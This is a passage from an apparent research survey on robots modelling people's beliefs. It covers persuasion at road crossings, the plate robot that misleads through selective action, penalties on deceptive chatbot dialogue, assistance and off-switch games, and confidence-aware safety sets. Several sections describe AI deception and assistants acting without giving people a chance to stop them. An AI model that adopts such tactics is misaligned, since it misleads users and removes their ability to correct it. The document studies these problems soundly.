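One reply is to let the robot influence people only through truthful signals, but it is hard to say what makes an action truthful. The plate robot, for example, brought one plate without saying anything false. Words raise a similar problem. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change people's decisions even when every disclosed fact is true.

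A strict version of the rule would make the robot act as if the person already knew its θ. The plate robot would then carry all four plates, at a cost to itself of 0.4. But it would also forbid a robot arm from swinging out to the right to show which cup it is reaching for, because a robot whose goal was already known would reach straight.

Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, propose a looser rule, under which a car publishes its signalling policy in advance and keeps to it. They explain it with a standard example from economics. A judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor commits to an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Half of those flagged are guilty, so the judge convicts everyone flagged,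 or 60% of defendants, despite knowing exactly how the investigation works.

The same numbers fit their model of a crossing. Suppose a car intends to go in 30% of encounters and signals by nudging forward. Another driver who pushes ahead gets 1 if the car stops and −2 if it goes. One who waits gets −1 if the car stops and 0 if it goes. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the car is at least 50% likely to go. If the car nudges every time it intends to go, and three times in seven when it intends to stop, a nudge means it is 50% likely to go. Drivers then wait whenever it nudges, which is in 60% of encounters.

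These signals don't help the drivers, whose average reward is 0.1 with or without them. If the car nudged only when it intended to go, their average would be 0.7, and they would be no more likely to drive into its path. The car chooses the vaguer policy because Peng and colleagues reward it for cautious driving whether or not caution is needed. So a policy can work against the people it influences even when it is public and the car follows it honestly.

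Distrust offers drivers some protection, because the car has to make its nudges more informative to influence a driver who gives them only part of their proper weight. In this example, no policy can persuade a driver who gives them less than two sevenths of that weight. Peng and colleagues' method eliminated collisions in simulation, but they assumed that the car knows how much each driver trusts it. Real drivers would also have to learn the car's policy before they could interpret its nudges.

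### Planning for a person who expects influence

A robot could instead plan as if everyone were rational in Losey and Sadigh's sense. With the confident prior, this protects even a trusting person, because the robot doesn't attempt a trick it expects to fail. But it protects nobody with the broad prior, since the trick then also works on rational people. The designer also has to solve the full Bayesian game, which isn't necessary when the robot models people as trusting.

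People reason about each other only to a limited depth, so a robot that reasons one step further can exploit them. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) measures the resulting harm as *regret*, which compares the victim's decision with the decision of someone who could see through the bluff. For the person who has just seen the robot bring one plate, the regret is 1, because they would earn 3 instead of 2 if they refused to help. The robot would then bring two more plates itself.

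The defence proposed there is to detect anomalies in the other agent's behaviour. This would not catch the plate robot on a single evening, because an honest robot with a higher θ would also have brought one plate.

### Penalizing false beliefs

A designer could also lower the robot's reward whenever the person ends up with a false belief. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, tried this with chatbots in conversations such as a house sale. They measured how far the listener's beliefs were from the truth after each statement, so a misleading answer counted against the speaker even if every sentence in it was true. Training against this measure reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. The listener was a language model, so the researchers could ask it what it believed at every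 turn, whereas a robot would have to infer a person's beliefs from their movements.

The penalty also has to be large enough. Suppose the plate robot loses η times the squared error in a trusting person's estimate after the first round. Under the broad prior, the person estimates 2/3 if the robot brings one plate and 1/6 if it brings two, while the truth is 0.2. The robot then does better by being honest if η is above about 1.8. Under the confident prior, the two estimates are 0.43 and 0.09. The misleading estimate is now closer to the truth, so η has to be nearly 10. A weight that keeps the robot honest with one person may therefore be too small for another.

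Designers must also decide which beliefs the penalty should cover. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) discusses the philosopher John Danaher's view that a robot's lies about the outside world are ethically much like human lies, but that a robot that conceals something about itself betrays people's expectations in a way that raises a special problem. On this view, the penalty should at least cover beliefs about the robot's goals and abilities. It would then apply to the plate robot but not to the hide-and-seek robot, whose opponent knows that it is trying to catch them.

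A penalty broad enough to cover every deception would also rule out some useful behaviour. A rehabilitation robot could no longer encourage a patient to move by feigning reluctance, and an opaque robot would lose reward for hiding its type even when hiding it would raise the person's score.

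## Does the problem disappear when the robot wants what the person wants?

A robot with the same goals as the person has nothing to gain by misleading them at their expense. But the person may not know what the robot believes, what it can do, or how it will interpret their actions, so the two can still get in each other's way by accident.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same world, and the person's reward function determines the reward for both. Only the person knows the function's parameters, θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it watches what the person does. The robot doesn't copy the person's desires, so if it learns that someone wants coffee, it should bring them coffee rather than want coffee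 itself.

The plate robot would not benefit from its trick in such a game. If it had the person's reward function, every plate it left for them to carry would reduce its reward as much as theirs.

The person also knows the robot's final goal, because it is whatever they want themselves, so the expert-peer assumption holds for that goal. But the robot acts on its current estimate of θ, and a robot that thinks someone wants tea will make tea even if they want coffee. To predict what the robot will do, the person has to know what it believes about them.

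The person can also influence that belief. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, the person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes a large batch. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth |
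|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 |

Making two staples is worth 0.02 more to the person now than making one of each, but a robot that takes this choice at face value concludes that the person strongly prefers staples. Making one of each instead gains the person 4.1 later. According to *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), this incentive to be informative is why the original name includes the word "cooperative".

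A person can teach like this only if they know how the robot will interpret the two items. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the state of the world and the robot's belief about θ. To follow their strategy, the person needs to know that belief. In the model, they can work it out by repeating the robot's calculation, because both sides start with the same prior and each sees everything the other does.

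This is Harsanyi's common prior assumption, and it is just as strong here. The optimal pair of strategies also requires the person and the robot to agree on their strategies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible in practice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the person's choices as signals to the robot, but still assumes that all the parameters of the game are common knowledge.

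### How the person's knowledge saves computation

A planner for the original game has to choose the robot's next action together with a rule that gives the person's next action for every possible θ. Suppose the robot and the person are cooking with two ingredients, and each can prepare either ingredient or wait. If the person might want any of six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules. With the robot's three actions, that makes 2,187 combinations at every step.

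*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) showed that the planner doesn't have to search through these rules. It works backwards from the last step, so at each earlier step it already has the robot's plan for responding to anything the person might do. Since the person knows the recipe, the planner can compute their best action under each recipe, and it only has to search over the robot's three actions. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. The older method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved six in 0.3 seconds.

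The planner can also allow for noisy choices, but it still calculates the value of each choice from the robot's actual plan, so the person in this model may choose the wrong action by accident but never because they misjudged how the robot will respond. This is close to the expert-peer assumption, with the robot's plan in place of its θ, and it saves computation for much the same reason.

The solutions can contain conventions that a real person might never guess. In one, the choice is between soup and a sandwich, and only the soup needs tomatoes. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing, so the robot interprets a pause as a request for a sandwich. It would interpret the pause the same way if a user had only stopped to think.

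In simulations with four recipes, Malik and colleagues found that the team made the right dish more than 90% of the time on average if the person taught the robot in this way. If the person acted as though the robot weren't there, the team succeeded about 70% of the time, or 41% if the person's choices were also noisy.

A pilot study with 12 people gave some evidence that people teach. Participants cooked with two virtual robots, one of which expected them to teach it. With five recipes, they succeeded more often with this robot, but the difference across all tasks was not significant (p = 0.08). Ten of the 12 preferred it. However, the researchers had told participants which robot was the "student" and which was the "observer", so they didn't have to work out how each robot would interpret their actions. Even so, many said they had behaved much the same with both.

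### A robot that nobody can correct

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot with exactly the right goal can still be impossible to correct. In its example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot take turns adding one more each. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Only the person knows which shape they want.

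Consider first a *literal* robot, which interprets the person's actions as if they were building alone. It gives the wide shape a 20% chance. The person wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. Someone building the wide shape alone would always do this, and someone building the tall one would do it half the time:

P(wide | side) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33

The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If the person had put their own block on top, the robot would have been certain of the tall shape and put the last block at the side. The robot therefore builds the tall shape whatever the person does. The same happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape, and assuming the person is more rational doesn't help.

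Lazarski and Fisac's solution is a robot that expects the person to anticipate a literal robot's response. They also assume that the literal robot sometimes picks the worse response. Each block in the right place scores 1 and each block in the wrong place scores −1. If we set the noise parameter for the literal robot to 1, it follows a block at the side with another at the side 34% of the time, and a block on top with another on top 12% of the time. The person's expected scores are then:

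| | Puts a block at the side | Puts a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants the wide shape** | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| **Wants the tall shape** | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A person does better to place a block at the side if they want the wide shape and at the top if they want the tall one. The new robot expects people to have worked this out. If it assumes they are fully rational, it treats a block at the side as conclusive evidence that the person wants the wide shape, whatever it believed before, and finishes that shape.

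Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible result if no two goals share a best action and signalling doesn't reduce performance on the task. The second condition holds here because the tall shape can be built in either order. The first can't hold if there are more goals than actions. For example, two placements can't distinguish three shapes. When both conditions hold, the calculation takes about as long as solving the game with known goals. Lazarski and Fisac checked it only on the block example, without human participants.

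### When the person can't work out what the robot believes

Like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Lazarski and Fisac assume that both sides know the robot's prior, so the person can compute the robot's belief after every action. Real users can rarely do this, because the prior may come from training data they have never seen and there may be too many goals to track. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a method that works in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

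With the literal robot, it matters a great deal that the person doesn't know the prior. If the robot initially gave the wide shape 40%, a block at the side would raise this to 57%, and the robot would finish correctly. If it started at 20%, the same block would raise this only to 33%, and the robot would get it wrong. The robot looks the same to the person in both cases, so they can't tell whether their hint has worked until the last block is in place.

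The new robot avoids this difficulty because a block at the side means the same thing under any prior, but the person has to know what it means. Suppose 80% of people want the tall shape, the robot's prior reflects this, and everyone places blocks as if they were alone. Half of those who want the tall shape will put their block at the side, and the robot will then build the wide one. It succeeds with 60% of people, while the literal robot succeeds with 80% by always building the tall shape. The new robot succeeds more often than the literal one only if more than half of people follow its convention.

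Earlier researchers raised a similar objection, that such robots depend too heavily on whether people really mean to teach. Lazarski and Fisac reply that the new robot at least responds to what people do. Someone who has learned the convention can get either shape from it, while nobody can get the wide shape from the literal robot. This argument is good for robots that people use often enough to learn their conventions, but weaker for a robot they meet once.

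### Misjudging what the robot can do

Even a person who can follow the robot's reasoning may be wrong about its abilities, as with the capable-or-limited robot. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied when a robot should correct such a mistake. In their model, the person and the robot want the same thing, but the person starts with a wrong idea of what the robot's actions will achieve.

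The task was to clear a table three times. The robot didn't know where one of the bins was, so it could knock that bin off the table while reaching for a bottle. It also couldn't lift the farther of two bottles if it was full of water. The person knew neither fact. The data table shows how many objects end up in the bins.

| | Person clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also empties the bottle |
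|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot does nothing** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Robot picks up the nearer bottle** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Robot tries to pick up both** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first the person only clears cups. Each time one of the robot's actions goes wrong, the person has a 90% chance of learning the right response to that action, but learns nothing about the robot's other actions.

If the robot does nothing, the team clears six objects over the three rounds. If it always tries to pick up both bottles, the team can expect to clear 0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56, so the robot should deliberately fail in the first round to show the person its limits. With only two rounds left, the team can expect to clear 3.6 objects if the robot fails first and 4 if it does nothing, so it should do nothing. Even with three rounds, it should do nothing if the person's chance of learning is below about 63%.

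In a study with 60 people, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues compared this robot with one that assumed people learn everything about it from a single failure, a milder version of the expert-peer assumption. The comparison robot started with the nearer bottle, because clearing one object is better than clearing none, and then tried to pick up both. But people had learned only about the bin from the first failure. In one group, six out of ten people didn't empty the bottle in the second round.

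Teams with the robot that expected gradual learning cleared 42% more objects when the robot had to infer what people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked people after each round and entered their answers into the software. Expecting gradual learning made a significant difference (p < 0.001), but giving the robot people's answers did not.

People still learned more slowly than the model predicted. In the group whose robot failed first and had to infer what they knew, 73% gave the right response in the second round, compared with the predicted 90%, though everyone did by the third. The experimenter had also helped them by explaining that the robot's motors had exceeded their limits and how this depends on distance and force. A user at home might see only that the robot had stopped, and would perhaps take longer to think of emptying the bottle.

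### A learner that models its teacher's beliefs

A teacher may also be wrong about how much a robot has learned. *Theory of mind* is the ability to infer what others believe from what they do. *Second-order* theory of mind extends this to beliefs about other people's beliefs or knowledge, such as what a teacher thinks the learner knows.

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025), in *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, point out that a teacher can misjudge both what a robot knows and how it learns. If the robot says that red cards belong in the first pile, the teacher may think it is certain, although it may not have ruled out that the pile is for diamonds. A teacher who doubts that the robot learns sensibly may ignore what it says. The researchers therefore had the learner begin its statements with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", depending on its confidence.

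Their 2026 card-sorting study turned this into a working system. The cards differ in colour, fill, number and shape, each of which has three values. Each rule uses one of these features and assigns a different value to each of two bins. For example, red cards go in the first bin, blue cards in the second, and green cards in either. There are 24 possible rules.

The learner assigns probabilities to the possible rules and to several models of the teacher, each of which includes an estimate of what the teacher thinks the learner believes about the rule. This framework is an *interactive POMDP*, a planning model in which the unknown state of the world includes the other agent's beliefs. Planning ahead in such a model takes far too much computation, so Callaghan and colleagues used it only to update the learner's beliefs. The learner can correct a misunderstanding when it detects one, but it can't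 plan a series of corrections.

Suppose every card in the first bin so far has been both red and a diamond. The teacher has colour in mind and assumes the learner is 90% sure that colour is what matters, but the learner gives colour and shape 50% each. The learner has to infer the 90% figure from the cards the teacher chooses. If it infers correctly, it finds a gap of 40 percentage points, which it weights by the probability that the teacher means colour. If the result exceeds a threshold set by the researchers, the learner tells the teacher that shape could still be what matters.

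In simulations with a biased teacher, the learner ended up 99% sure of the correct model of that teacher. Callaghan and colleagues also ran a study with 30 people, after recruiting 35 and excluding three who hadn't understood the task and two because of a software fault. Each participant taught the belief-tracking learner and the two comparison learners, and could earn an extra dollar by ending the session as soon as the learner knew the rule.

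The timing of the messages helped even apart from their content. After a single statement, which all three learners chose in the same way, participants picked more informative cards with the belief-tracking learner than with the learner that made its longer statements at random moments (p < 0.0006). The learner that copied only the belief-tracking learner's timing also did better than the random one (p < 0.025). The messages about the teacher's beliefs improved the results further.

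Participants' average ratings were less clear-cut:

| | Belief-tracking | Same timing | Random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How useful the feedback was | 3.62 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| Confidence in understanding what the learner knew | 2.90 | 2.45 | 2.66 |
| Confidence that the learner knew the rule, when trying to stop | 3.23 | 3.18 | 3.02 |

Only the differences in usefulness were significant. Participants placed fewer cards before successfully ending the session with the belief-tracking learner than with the learner that had the same timing (p < 0.044), but the overall comparison of the three learners was not significant (p < 0.082). They also tried to end the session too early less often with the belief-tracking learner, but not significantly so (p < 0.1 across the three learners, and p < 0.065 against the one with the same timing). Neither total teaching time nor the number of unnecessary cards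 placed after the learner had learned the rule changed significantly, although participants had a financial reason to avoid placing those cards.

So people taught better, but there is only weak evidence that they got better at telling when the learner had understood. A real improvement may have been too small to show clearly with 30 people and an easy task. Callaghan and colleagues recommend a harder task for the next test.

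### Deciding when to stop a robot

A person supervising a robot also has to judge whether the robot has understood, and a mistake may be much worse than a few unnecessary cards. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes an assistance game in which the robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the robot is unsure what the person wants and the person is reasonably rational, the robot does better to wait, because the person will allow good actions and stop bad ones. But the person needs some idea of what the robot is about to do, and the paper leaves uncertainty about the robot's plans as a possible extension.

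Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, examined what happens when each side has information that the other lacks. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and both sides receive the same payoff if the code runs:

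| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a person with the new system says yes and a person with the old one says no, so the average payoff is 1. The assistant does better if it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, which raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even an assistant that has exactly the same goals as the person may act without giving them a chance to stop it.

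If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, it could ask every time, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant that can convey everything it has observed loses nothing by always leaving the decision to the person. But in some of their examples, an assistant that can send more messages, though still not enough to convey everything, asks less often.

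A robot that shares a person's goals isn't working against them, but before intervening, the person still needs to know what it believes, what it can do and how it will interpret the intervention. Someone who sees a robot fail to lift a bottle may think it is broken and switch it off, when it was only showing them what it couldn't do. If a person pauses in the kitchen to see what the robot does next, the robot may interpret the pause as an instruction to make a sandwich.

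The block example shows how much a person can gain by knowing the robot's belief. Suppose the person wants the wide shape, has put a block at the side, and can still stop the literal robot before it places the last block. Stopping it scores 1 for the person's own block. Letting it continue scores 2 if the robot initially gave the wide shape a 40% probability, and 0 if it gave 20%. If the two are equally likely and the person doesn't know which is true, both choices score 1 on average. If the person knew the robot's belief, they would stop it only when it was about to make a mistake, and would score 1.5 on average.

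## What if the robot's model of the person's beliefs is wrong?

A robot that allows for people's mistaken beliefs about it has to estimate what those beliefs are, and this estimate may be wrong too. It is also unclear where the modelling should stop, since people have beliefs about the robot's beliefs as well as its goals. Some engineers would rather skip the inference and guard against anything a person might do.

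### How many levels of belief does a robot need?

Harsanyi's lottery stops the regress of beliefs about beliefs, but only if everyone knows its odds. Without this common prior, a designer has to cut the regress off at some level. The expert-peer assumption also cuts it off, and does so very early.

The crossing game from the first section shows what further levels could add. Economists' *level-k* models start with a player who does not think about the other side. Suppose a level-1 driver tries for the largest payoff, the payoff of 3 for going first. A level-2 driver expects the other driver to be at level 1, a level-3 driver expects a level-2 driver, and so on.

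| Level | Aggressive driver | Careful driver who thinks the other is aggressive | Careful driver who thinks the other is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| 2 | Goes | Yields | Yields |
| 3 | Goes | Yields | Goes |
| 4 | Goes | Yields | Yields |

In the last column, the prediction flips at every level, so adding a level doesn't bring the robot closer to the truth unless it knows at which level the driver stops reasoning. In the other two columns, the prediction doesn't change after level 2. The driver's belief about the other car's θ therefore often matters more than how many levels they reason through, and this is the belief that empathetic estimation adds.

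Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used people's choices in games designed for the purpose to estimate how many steps each person reasons about others' rationality. Of the participants, 93% were rational, 71% also believed that others were rational, 44% also believed that others held this belief, and 22% went at least one step further. By analogy, a model of what the person thinks the robot expects of them would matter for a little under half of people, and the next level for about a fifth. A robot that stops at the second-order belief would therefore still leave out something that many people consider.

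People may also use higher levels of reasoning with a machine than with each other. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, paired participants with computer players and told them the computers were fully rational. Participants showed higher levels of reasoning than they did with human partners. Drivers are not told that a robotaxi is fully rational, so the size of this effect on the road is unknown.

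Level-k models also require everyone to think that the other side reasons less far than they do. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, tested this by having people play two games and then say how much each was worth to them. In one game, the opponent had a single best action whatever the participant did. According to the models, participants who thought their opponent was rational should have valued the other game more. About half of all choices contradicted the models, and the share was 64% among participants who believed their opponent was rational.

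One explanation is that some people think their opponent reasons better than they do, as they easily might when the opponent is a computer. However, 72% of participants reasoned the same way against an economics PhD student as against an undergraduate, so an opponent's apparent sophistication may matter less than one would expect.

People differ in how deeply they reason about others, and designers can handle this in two ways. *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* (Kets, 2014) extends Harsanyi's types to players who stop reasoning at some depth, so one model can include people who stop at different depths. Halevy and colleagues instead assume only that people respond sensibly to some belief about a rational opponent. Under that assumption, a careful driver at the crossing who thinks the robot is aggressive must yield, but one who thinks the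 robot is careful could yield or go, so the robot should be ready for both.

### When people start from different probabilities

Harsanyi's solution requires a common prior. Morris (1995) asked in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* why economists let people differ in their preferences but not in their prior probabilities. The question also applies to robots, because engineers and drivers are unlikely to start with the same prior probabilities.

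Suppose, as in the first section, that 60% of cars are aggressive, and that a robot assumes everyone knows this. Careful drivers then always yield in equilibrium, so the robot concludes that any driver who goes is aggressive. But suppose a careful driver thinks that only 20% of robotaxis are aggressive and that the rest will yield. This driver expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2 from going and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 from yielding. The driver therefore goes, and the robot becomes certain, wrongly, that the driver is aggressive. This is a milder form of the expert-peer error, because the robot assumes only that the person knows the right odds, not that they know its θ.

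A common prior also changes how a robot should interpret disagreement. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) gives the example of an asset worth either 1 or 2. Its owner thinks there is a two-thirds chance it is worth 1, and so values it at 4/3. A buyer thinks there is a two-thirds chance it is worth 2, and so values it at 5/3. Both would trade at 3/2, even though each knows exactly what the other thinks. With a common prior this could not happen, because each would take the other's willingness to trade as a sign that the other had seen something relevant.

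A robot that relies on a common prior would make the same inference about people. If a worker steps on a cable that the robot thinks is live, the robot would become less sure that it is. That change is sensible if the worker has just switched off the power, but not if they have always assumed such cables are harmless.

Lipman's main result is more reassuring, since a model with a common prior can reproduce almost any set of different opinions, up to whatever level of belief the modeller chooses. It does this by replacing a difference of opinion with a difference in information. For example, there might be four equally likely cases, with the asset worth 1 in cases A and B, and 2 in cases C and D. The owner cannot tell A, B and C apart, and the buyer cannot tell A, C and D apart. In case A, the owner therefore gives a two-thirds chance to 1 and the buyer a two-thirds chance to 2, as before,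 although both started from the same odds.

The difference appears one level higher, where the owner is no longer sure what the buyer thinks, because the owner cannot rule out case B, in which the buyer would know that the asset was worth 1. Adding more cases moves the difference to a higher level, and a robot that tracks only two or three levels would miss it. The robot's designer can keep a common prior as long as the types include people's opinions. For example, one type of careful driver might think that 20% of robotaxis are aggressive, and another that 60% are.

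The result requires that nobody rules out something that another party considers possible. A robot breaks this condition if it knows it is aggressive but is sure that a person is certain it is careful. The designer can restore the condition by giving the simulated person a small doubt that the robot is careful. This is wise anyway, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so a simulated person with no doubt would never learn that the robot is aggressive.

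Designers can also drop the assumption that the robot and the person share a common prior. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the claim that "anything can happen" without one. A wrong starting belief also doesn't always ruin the estimate. Soltanian and Zhang's N-PACE recovered from fairly large errors about what the other car initially believed.

### Noticing that the model doesn't fit

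A model of someone's goals and beliefs has more parts than a model of their goals alone, so it can be wrong in more ways. A designer can't anticipate every error, but the robot can check whether its predictions are failing. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this by treating λ, the noise parameter in the formula for noisy rationality, as the robot's confidence in its model rather than as a trait of the person. If someone's actions look irrational, the robot infers that its model is missing something and spreads its forecast over more possibilities.

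In an invented example, a robot thinks that a driver is careful and expects the robot to go, so it assumes that going is worth −2 to the driver and yielding is worth 1. The robot gives a 90% probability to its model fitting the driver well (λ = 1), in which case the driver has a 5% chance of going at each step. It gives a 10% probability to a poor fit (λ = 0.05), in which case the chance is 46%. In fact, the driver expects the robot to yield and keeps going.

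| Times the driver has gone | Probability that the model fits | Forecast that the driver goes next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 1 | 48% | 26% |
| 2 | 9% | 43% |

With λ fixed at 1, the forecast would have stayed at 5%. The adaptive robot has learned not to rely on its forecast, which may be enough to make it wait even though it has not discovered what the driver believes.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying past them. The drone assumed that people walk straight to places in its model. One version adapted λ, and two others kept it fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10. When people did walk straight to a place in the model, all three performed about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that wasn't in the model, the adaptive version kept further from them than the other two and still reached its goal sooner. When people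 headed for a place that wasn't in the model, the adaptive version kept about the same distance as the others but was several seconds faster.

The researchers replayed recorded walks in these tests, so the people could not react to the drone. The planner also rejected a path only if the chance of a collision exceeded 1% at a single moment, which can understate the risk of the whole path. Two moments with a 1% risk each could add up to almost 2%. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a later journal article on the method, accordingly says the chosen safety level holds only "to a good approximation".

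Early warning matters most at high speed. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) simulates a car approaching an intersection at 21 metres per second with the right of way. Another driver pulls out past a stop sign, though the prediction software expects them to stay put like the cars around them. If the car tracks its confidence in the predictions, it detects the danger 47.8 metres before the stop line, about 2.3 seconds away. Otherwise it detects the danger at 5.83 metres, brakes as hard as it can and crashes. The method has to run fast to be useful, and *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues the work of making it faster.

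Confidence tracking can't detect a wrong explanation that fits the behaviour. In the third section's example, an aggressive driver who mistakes a careful robot for an aggressive one drives on 60% of the time, which is how often an expert-peer robot expects a careful driver to drive on. The robot would grow confident that the driver was careful, and its predictions would fit the driver's behaviour until the driver realized their mistake and began to drive on more often. A robot that monitors its own predictions therefore still needs to consider what the driver believes.

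### Guarding against everything a person could do

Some safety software makes no inferences about the person. It treats the encounter as a game in which the person does everything physically possible to cause a collision and the robot does everything possible to prevent one. A solver works backwards from the collision to find every combination of positions and speeds from which the person could force a crash within a fixed time. Engineers call this set a *backward reachable tube*. The robot follows its normal plan until it reaches the edge of the set, and then a safety controller takes over.

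If the robot starts outside the set, nothing the person does can cause a collision within that time, whatever they want or believe. This guarantee depends on accurate sensors and a correct model of how hard each side can brake, accelerate and turn. It is stronger than Soltanian and Zhang's worst-case planning, which assumed the worst about the other car's θ and still led to two collisions in 300 runs. A safety set doesn't depend on θ because it covers the worst actions the other driver could take.

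Planning for the worst case can make a robot too cautious. Suppose a robotaxi wants to merge in front of a car that is travelling 3 metres per second faster. The robotaxi can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and the other car at 5. Within two seconds, the other car could close a gap of 3 × 2 + ½ × (5 − 3) × 2² = 10 metres, so the robotaxi must not merge into a smaller one. If it could count on the other driver to brake at 1 metre per second squared or more, the gap would shrink by only about 1.1 metres. In heavy traffic, a 10-metre gap may never appear, and the robotaxi would wait indefinitely. Roboticists call this the *frozen robot* problem.

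*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) combines a safety set with confidence tracking. The robot uses a leader-follower game to predict the other driver, without knowing which of them will lead. It ignores very unlikely trajectories and computes the safety set for the remaining range of braking, acceleration and steering. If the driver stops behaving as the game predicts, more trajectories become likely and the set grows back towards the full worst case.

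They simulated 20 encounters for each kind of driver in each setting. The table shows the paper's override rate, a measure of how often the safety controller overrode the robot's plan.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full set | Roundabout, adaptive set | Highway, full set | Highway, adaptive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it noisily | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
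| Ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

There were no collisions with either set. This is weak evidence of safety, because zero collisions in the adaptive set's 120 encounters is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 2.5%.

When confidence tracking was removed from the method, the robot collided with drivers who ignored it in 25% of encounters. When confidence tracking was kept but the model assumed that people never react to the robot, there were no collisions, but the safety controller intervened about as often as with the full set.

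Tian, Sun and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between real drivers. The adaptive set flagged fewer as unsafe than the full set did, but still flagged some. Even a set that allowed only for what the other driver actually did in the next two seconds was more cautious than real drivers. People evidently accept positions from which the other driver could force a crash because they trust the other driver not to.

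The model inside this safety system still makes the expert-peer assumption. It assumes that a driver who follows responds to the robot's actual path, and that a driver who leads predicts the robot's response from the robot's true reward function. Expanding the safety set limits the harm when a driver is mistaken about the robot, but the set expands only after the driver does something the model didn't expect. Until then, the robot uses the smaller set, which has no worst-case guarantee.

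### Planning for several possible goals

A less drastic precaution is to plan for everything the person might plausibly want. Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that an oncoming car will go straight and a 40% chance that it will turn left across the robot's path. Entering the crossing carries no penalty if the car goes straight and a penalty of 100 if it turns, while waiting carries a penalty of 5. A robot that plans only for the likelier goal enters, but one that averages over both calculates an expected penalty of 40 for entering, so it waits. Chen and colleagues' empathetic cars acted only on the most probable combination of types and ignored the rest.

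Averaging requires good probabilities, which are slow to compute when the robot must solve another game for each possible goal. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, did most of this computation in advance by training neural networks. One network turns the other car's recent movements into a distribution over an abstract code, and a second turns samples of the code into possible destinations. During training, a game solver computes how the cars would drive for each destination, and the networks adjust until the computed driving matches the recorded driving. On the road, the robot can estimate the destination without the solver, drawing 1,000 samples in about 7 milliseconds.

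The method's estimates also stay uncertain when behaviour reveals little. In a simulated highway test, a driver who wanted to go faster was stuck behind a slower car. Anyone in that position would have driven the same way, so the method gave a wide range of possible desired speeds, close to its initial assumption.

Jain and colleagues then simulated 1,500 encounters at an intersection, where the other car either turned left or went straight. They counted an encounter as a collision if the cars came closer together than they ever did when the robot knew the other car's destination. The table gives collision rates for encounters where the other car turned left.

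| What the robot planned for | Other car arrived first | Robot arrived first |
|---|---|---|
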